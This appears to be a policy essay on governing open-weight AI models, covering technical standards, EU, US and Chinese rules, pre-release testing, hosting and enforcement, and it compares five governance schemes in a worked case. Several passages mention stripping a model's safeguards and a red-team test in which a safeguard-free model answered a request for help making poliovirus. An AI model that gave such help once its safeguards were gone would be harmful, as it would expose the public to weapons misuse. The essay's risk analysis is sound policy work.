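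Wider adoption of the tests can even increase the temptation to skip them, because a developer that does so can release its model while careful rivals wait for results. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did not lead DeepSeek or Alibaba to present comparable ones.

Developers have some reasons to be careful. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data although no law required it, perhaps because K3 had attracted criticism and talk of bans. Banks and hospitals may also prefer a tested model. Some voluntary compliance is therefore likely, which would reduce accidents among ordinary users.

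Standards made this way would do less against deliberate misuse. A company that ignores a compatibility standard mostly harms itself. But if nine developers withhold models with a dangerous ability and a tenth releases one, anyone can download it. Vermeer similarly doubts that the Internet's norms would suit AI development by competitors and adversaries who do not share them.

Someone could penalize those who ignore a standard, as insurers and cities did with electrical codes and large companies have done with email. The email protocol of 1982 let a sender put any address in the "from" line. Engineers later published ways to verify senders, but many companies did not use them. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require verification from anyone who sent bulk email to their users, and senders that did not comply risked having their messages rejected.

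Cloud companies and model-sharing websites could likewise refuse to host models that lack test results. This would affect developers that want business customers and most users of the largest models, who depend on hosts. It would be weaker than the email rule, because a message to a Gmail user has to pass through Google's servers, whereas people can copy weights from any site that still offers them.

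### Formats and agent protocols

The incentive behind Internet standards also exists in other parts of AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability (systems can connect) from regulatory interoperability (different countries' rules are consistent). Companies have a direct reason to want technical interoperability, and those that sell in several countries also gain from consistent rules, as boiler makers gained from a single code. But common rules save money only for companies that would otherwise have to follow several sets of rules, and a developer can post weights online without following any.

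File formats show how safety can spread along with compatibility. Developers used to share weights mostly in a format that could run hidden commands when someone opened the file. Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a format that stores only the numbers and a description of them. Once common software supported it, developers had a good reason to use it, because people are less likely to download a file that their software cannot load or that their security staff distrust.

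Agent protocols are similar. AI agents carry out tasks by using other software, such as calendars and databases. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to connect to such tools. OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation that several companies support. This moved it from one company's control to shared control, as had happened with QUIC. A company whose tool does not support a common protocol loses customers whose agents cannot use it.

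Bommasani and colleagues' advice to act early fits well here, because these protocols will be hard to change once other companies have built on them. The first version of Anthropic's protocol had no standard way to check who was connecting to a tool over the Internet. A revision in March 2025 added one, before most of today's users had built anything on the protocol.

A future version could require an agent to prove which person or company it acts for, and a bank could refuse to deal with agents that did not. Even someone running an open-weight model at home would then have to comply to use the bank's services. The requirement would not affect a person who uses the same model to search a copy of a hospital's software for flaws, because that work does not require connecting to anyone else's computer.

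## Dividing governance among industry, government and civil society

Under shared governance, companies, government and civil society (groups such as universities, charities and professional bodies) divide the work of making rules, testing models and enforcing the rules. A bank, for example, can refuse to deal with AI agents that break a safety rule, but it has no power over someone who uses the same model and doesn't need the bank. Governments have power over such users, but they often know less about the models than the companies that make them.

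### The argument for sharing the work

The case for shared governance has four premises:

1. No single party has the knowledge, authority and public trust needed to govern open-weight models.
2. Earlier arrangements that mixed private and public rules reduced harm.
3. The conditions that made those arrangements work also hold for open weights.
4. The people who release models will take part.

#### Knowledge and capture

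Developers know their models best, but they earn money from releasing them or selling access. Governments can compel people, but NTIA conceded in its 2024 recommendations that the US government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Universities and charities may be more trusted, but they cannot compel anyone and usually have little computing power.

Critics answer that the companies with the most knowledge will end up writing their own rules. The White House's testing framework of August 2026, which exempts open-weight models, gives them some grounds. According to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), staff from Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, took part in the meetings on the framework, and the participants discussed open models. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy,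 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Companies that make closed models face the same accusation. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to forbid everything that makes open models good.

Companies would have even more influence if they governed themselves, and a government working alone would still have to ask them for advice. A shared system is protected from this influence when the people who judge a model are independent of the people who profit from it. Steamboat inspectors depended on fees from boat owners until Congress changed this in 1852. Under the American accord described below, each AI company hires its own auditor, which repeats that mistake. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors and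 pay them from it.

#### Who answers for a failure

The boiler code is the best evidence for the second premise. Engineers wrote it, states made it law and insurers helped to enforce it, but how much it contributed to the fall in deaths is uncertain.

Dividing a job among many parties can also mean that nobody does it. Thousands of companies relied on OpenSSL before 2014, but hardly any of them paid for its upkeep. The American review of AI models could have the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports that various administration officials will run it, rather than a single agency. If they let a dangerous model through, each could blame another.

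This is a good objection to a vague division of labour, but a weaker one when each task is assigned to a named body. For example, an inspector had to sign a certificate for each boiler.

#### Speed

The older arrangements worked because inspectors could find a boiler's owner, test the boiler against a known standard and learn from accidents. For open-weight models, officials can find most developers of leading models and most hosting companies, and tests of hacking ability are fairly good. But there may be too little time to learn from accidents.

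Shared rule-making is slow. Engineers took almost five years to agree on the Internet protocol QUIC, and NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the President's order to the report. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so a government that started a similar inquiry when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability would probably finish after an open model had it too.

Testing is much faster than rule-making. The British and American testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 within days of its release. A shared system could therefore keep up with new models if its members agreed on the thresholds and responses in advance, leaving only the testing to be done after each release.

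#### Developers who refuse

Foreign and anonymous developers are the hardest problem for shared governance. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's closed models on 12 June 2026, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Lawfare reports that Z.ai used a permissive licence and promised borderless access in its marketing. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, so Washington can no longer threaten to list it, which was one of its main means of pressure on the company.

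Still, few developers can train a leading model, and most of them want customers, investors and chips. An anonymous person can strip a model's safeguards or leak its weights, but is very unlikely to have trained it. Some developers have also adopted limits that no law required. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training data. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has published a plan to move from monitored API access to full release of the weights. SmarterX reports that the company will widen access only when the evidence supports it.

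The fourth premise is therefore true of many developers but not all. That is enough to reduce ordinary accidents, but if a model could help someone start an epidemic, a single developer who refused would defeat the system.

### Law and commitments in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for open models. A developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers from the first two duties if they publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences with special terms for large commercial users, so Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption.

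Open models lose the exemption if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must test it, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

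These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Enterprise DNA notes. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers follow the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers of open models to focus on documentation, warnings to users and safeguards before release.

People who modify a model have few duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally counts as a developer only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

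#### The United States

No federal law deals specifically with open weights. Enterprise DNA reports that the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended conflicting state laws for three years, has stalled in the House of Representatives, and that companies face 14 different sets of state rules.

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the White House published some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

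| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

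The auditors have no deadline. The accord also does not cover most of the strongest open models, because no Chinese company signed it. Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model at the start of December, did not sign it either.

#### China

China's government encourages open models and also keeps the power to stop them. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for openness but also for AI to be secure and controllable (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). China's 2023 rules on generative AI give development and security equal emphasis. Özcan and colleagues write that these rules cover open and closed models but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for dangerous abilities.

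Webster has no doubt that officials could prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that they did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. The releases also benefit China by bringing its technology into businesses around the world and helping startups find investors and staff. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they also benefit from other people being able to run the models.

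It is uncertain what might change the Chinese government's mind. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already checks the identity of people who go online and the best models can need hardware costing millions of dollars. He considers a cyber threat to China's own interests more plausible as a cause.

### Who does each task now

#### Testing before release

Developers test their own models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test theirs before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions notes that these agreements give CAISI no legal power to delay or block a model or to publish its findings.

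The August framework adds a government review of up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the review the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access even for the company's employees. The National Security Agency has a key role in the programme. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

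The US government arranges early tests for closed models but has no such programme for open ones, which companies cannot withdraw after release as they can closed models. AISI published its comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models the month after Z.ai released the weights.

Civil society groups can test an open model without anyone's permission once it is public. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but establishing whether the answer would have worked takes specialists and sometimes laboratory trials.

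#### Setting thresholds

Developers mostly set their own limits on how dangerous a model may be. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and added safeguards. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, yet DeepSeek had released it with minimal restrictions. General benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been safer than the comparison suggests, but there was no common threshold for judging both models.

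In the American framework, a covered model is closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. Fortune's source said that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two terms. The tests for cyber abilities are classified, so outside researchers cannot check whether a model should be covered.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is clear but crude. NTIA warned in 2024 that such thresholds go out of date. Llama 3 8B, for example, did better on several tests than Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights. NTIA also noted that some tools for designing proteins and DNA have only a few hundred million weights. A threshold based on size would miss them even if they were more useful to a bioterrorist than a large chatbot. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but only if someone notices the model first.

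#### Hosting and distribution

Model-sharing websites and cloud companies set their own rules for which models they carry, and some check files for ordinary security problems. Guardian, a commercial tool that works with Hugging Face, has found vulnerabilities in thousands of open models, according to Özcan and colleagues. These checks look for hidden code and similar faults, so a model could pass them and still give useful advice on making a virus.

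MacCarthy wants the law to use model-hosting sites and cloud providers as gatekeepers. Someone who wants a model usually downloads it from a site like Hugging Face or runs it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. He compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control and argues that a ban would push the models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary users.

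A ban would probably keep most ordinary users from getting a model, but people with a strong motive will generally try harder than others to find a copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people would download a model and that ten of them want to cause an epidemic. If a ban stops 99 per cent of the ordinary users but only half of the ten, about 1,000 people still get the model, including five who want to cause an epidemic.

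#### Incident reporting

The EU requires reports of serious incidents only from developers of models with systemic risk. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Volunteers and research groups also collect cases from the news.

All of this depends on someone knowing that a model was involved. The House chairmen describe break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A developer often cannot see such use, so a duty to report would have to fall on the victim or on any company that hosted the model. The chairmen also found that companies' use of Chinese models is hard to track, because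 people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

#### Paying for defences

No one has a general duty to pay for protection against misuse of open models. AI companies give money and access to selected defenders, foundations support some open-source maintainers, and everyone else buys what they can afford. Özcan and colleagues want public and charitable funders to support research on safeguards that still work after a model is released. They welcome private investment in tools for securing AI systems, but want the tools to stay affordable for hospitals, power grids and other public services.

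#### Enforcement

The Commission's powers are the clearest. In the United States, the Commerce Department can act the most abruptly. It issued its June order to Anthropic as an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review describes the order as a secret letter issued without warning. MacCarthy considers the American testing framework "voluntary in name only", because companies that do not cooperate risk export controls or some other intervention. That threat works on American companies with closed models but has little effect on a foreign company that has already published its weights.

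### Five schemes

#### Collect, evaluate and act

NTIA's 2024 plan gave the main role to the federal government, which would repeat three steps, starting with collecting evidence. For each risk, officials would keep one or more early indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. The best closed models are a useful indicator, because open models will probably be able to do the same things later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway".

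Next, officials would compare the evidence with the thresholds. If a model crossed one and the marginal risk clearly outweighed the benefit, they would act. They could require a licence before release, limit public access to a hosted service, order platforms not to carry the weights, or leave the weights unrestricted and control something else, such as the physical materials for a weapon.

CAISI and AISI now provide part of the evidence by comparing open and closed models. Nothing comparable exists for the rest of the plan, since the US government has not published thresholds for open models or said what would happen if a model crossed one. NTIA also accepted that limits on weights depend largely on other countries agreeing to them.

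#### The Carnegie statement

In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, brought together 18 people from companies, universities and civil society, including staff of Anthropic, Meta and Hugging Face. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, list seven points on which they found common ground:

1. Open and closed models both have a legitimate place, but a few models, mostly future ones, may need a more restricted release.
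2. Openness comes in degrees, and publishing weights is only one part of it.
3. Publishing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm that a model can do.
4. Decisions should depend on marginal risks and benefits, with stricter tests for more capable models.
5. No compelling evidence yet showed that a major company had released an open model it clearly should not have.
6. Release decisions are partly value judgements, so whoever makes them should explain them and apply the same standards each time.
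7. Open models are different from open-source software.

The fifth point was tentative even then, and it is harder to defend now that Z.ai has published a model that can build complete cyberattacks. The first point has held up better, because the companies that argued in July 2026 all accepted it in some form. But the group listed who should decide on a release, and with what authority, among 17 questions for further research.

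#### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model as openly as its demonstrated safety allows. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank give sensitive data only to approved users. Other people could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

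Three groups would share the work of governing open-weight models. Developers, investors and platforms would build and distribute the models. Government institutes and independent experts would set the thresholds and run the tests. Governments and public bodies would enforce the rules and prepare society for misuse. Specialists in biology and chemistry would have a permanent role, modelled on the scientific board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

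This plan gives researchers much of what they want from open weights. Its weakness is the middle tier, where one approved user can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA 1. A sandbox reduces that risk but makes researchers dependent on the company that runs it. Özcan and colleagues also rely on developers to accept their assigned tiers until a government makes them legally binding.

#### Compulsory tests

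In July, Anthropic proposed compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Weaker models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt. MacCarthy goes further and would ban any model from being sold or offered in the United States unless it passed the tests.

Such tests can be useful for open models even though anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. Testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. This answers people who consider the tests pointless better than MacCarthy's reply that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models. That is true, but a closed model's developer can respond when that happens.

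MacCarthy also thinks compulsory tests would help in talks with China. By exempting open models, the United States gives Chinese companies the benefit of its market and asks for nothing in return.

#### The safe harbour

American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms directly. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes giving this protection, called a safe harbour, to companies that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

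The think tank argues that developers use Chinese models partly because American companies release open models irregularly, which makes planning hard. Regular American releases would also lower prices, because many hosting companies could compete to run the same model.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. If they are right that security does not require an exemption, companies may not consider one worth giving up their weights. Companies that do value it highly may hope to cooperate on more than security. The bargain works best if Just Security is right that the companies mainly lack clarity, because Congress could then specify what they may discuss and exclude prices and products. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators, who would know that a failed test meant a missed deadline.

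### A worked case

Suppose a company in a country with no AI law launches a new model as a hosted service and promises to publish the weights in ten days, roughly as much time as Moonshot left with K3. A government institute tests the hosted model and finds that it can guide people with little training through difficult laboratory work on dangerous viruses, well past the threshold experts set. Closed models have the same ability, but their safeguards work. The company has read the results and still intends to publish.

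| Scheme | In the ten days before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Collect, evaluate and act | Officials have a response ready and can warn hosts and other governments | They can order American platforms to remove the weights, if Congress has given them the power |
| Carnegie statement | Companies and scientists can cite it to press for a delay | Nothing |
| Release in tiers | The company can give the weights to approved laboratories only, if it agrees | Platforms that follow the tiers can refuse the model |
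| Compulsory tests | Release is illegal in countries that have the law | Hosts and businesses in those countries have to drop the model |
| Safe harbour | Nothing, since the company does not want American antitrust protection | Customers may have a safer American model to use instead |

None of the five can stop the release by itself, because none has authority in the country where it is needed. Officials would make the best use of the ten days by persuading that country's government to step in. If the company were Chinese, the Chinese government could prevent the release, and Dario Amodei thinks China may cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. Governments could make such a request much more easily if they had agreed on the test beforehand, since a request based on a secret American threshold would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

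The AI Act already covers foreign companies that put a model on the European market, and the Commission counts posting a model on a public website as doing so. The Commission could order the company to withhold or withdraw the model, and could fine the company. The fine would matter to a company with European customers, but a company without any could ignore it. Such a company could also exclude Europe in its licence, and the Act's duties would then pass to whoever built the model into a European product.

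The United States has fewer options. The company has signed no accord, the testing framework does not cover open models, and an export licence would not apply to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad. Washington could add the company to the Entity List or deny it chips, but that would hinder its next model without restricting this one. It could also ask American platforms not to host the weights, and they might well agree, but the company could still distribute the file from its own server.

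Ten days is also too short for a thorough test. Without the weights, the institute can't fine-tune the model, so it may underestimate what the model can do once others fine-tune it. A rule that developers must give testers the weights a month or two before release would solve both problems for companies that comply.

Once a model's weights are out, removing them from the large platforms would still help by reducing casual use, even if the most determined people keep their copies. Further protection depends on what an attacker needs besides the model, including DNA, equipment and some skill. But the new American policy on screening DNA orders does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded buyers.
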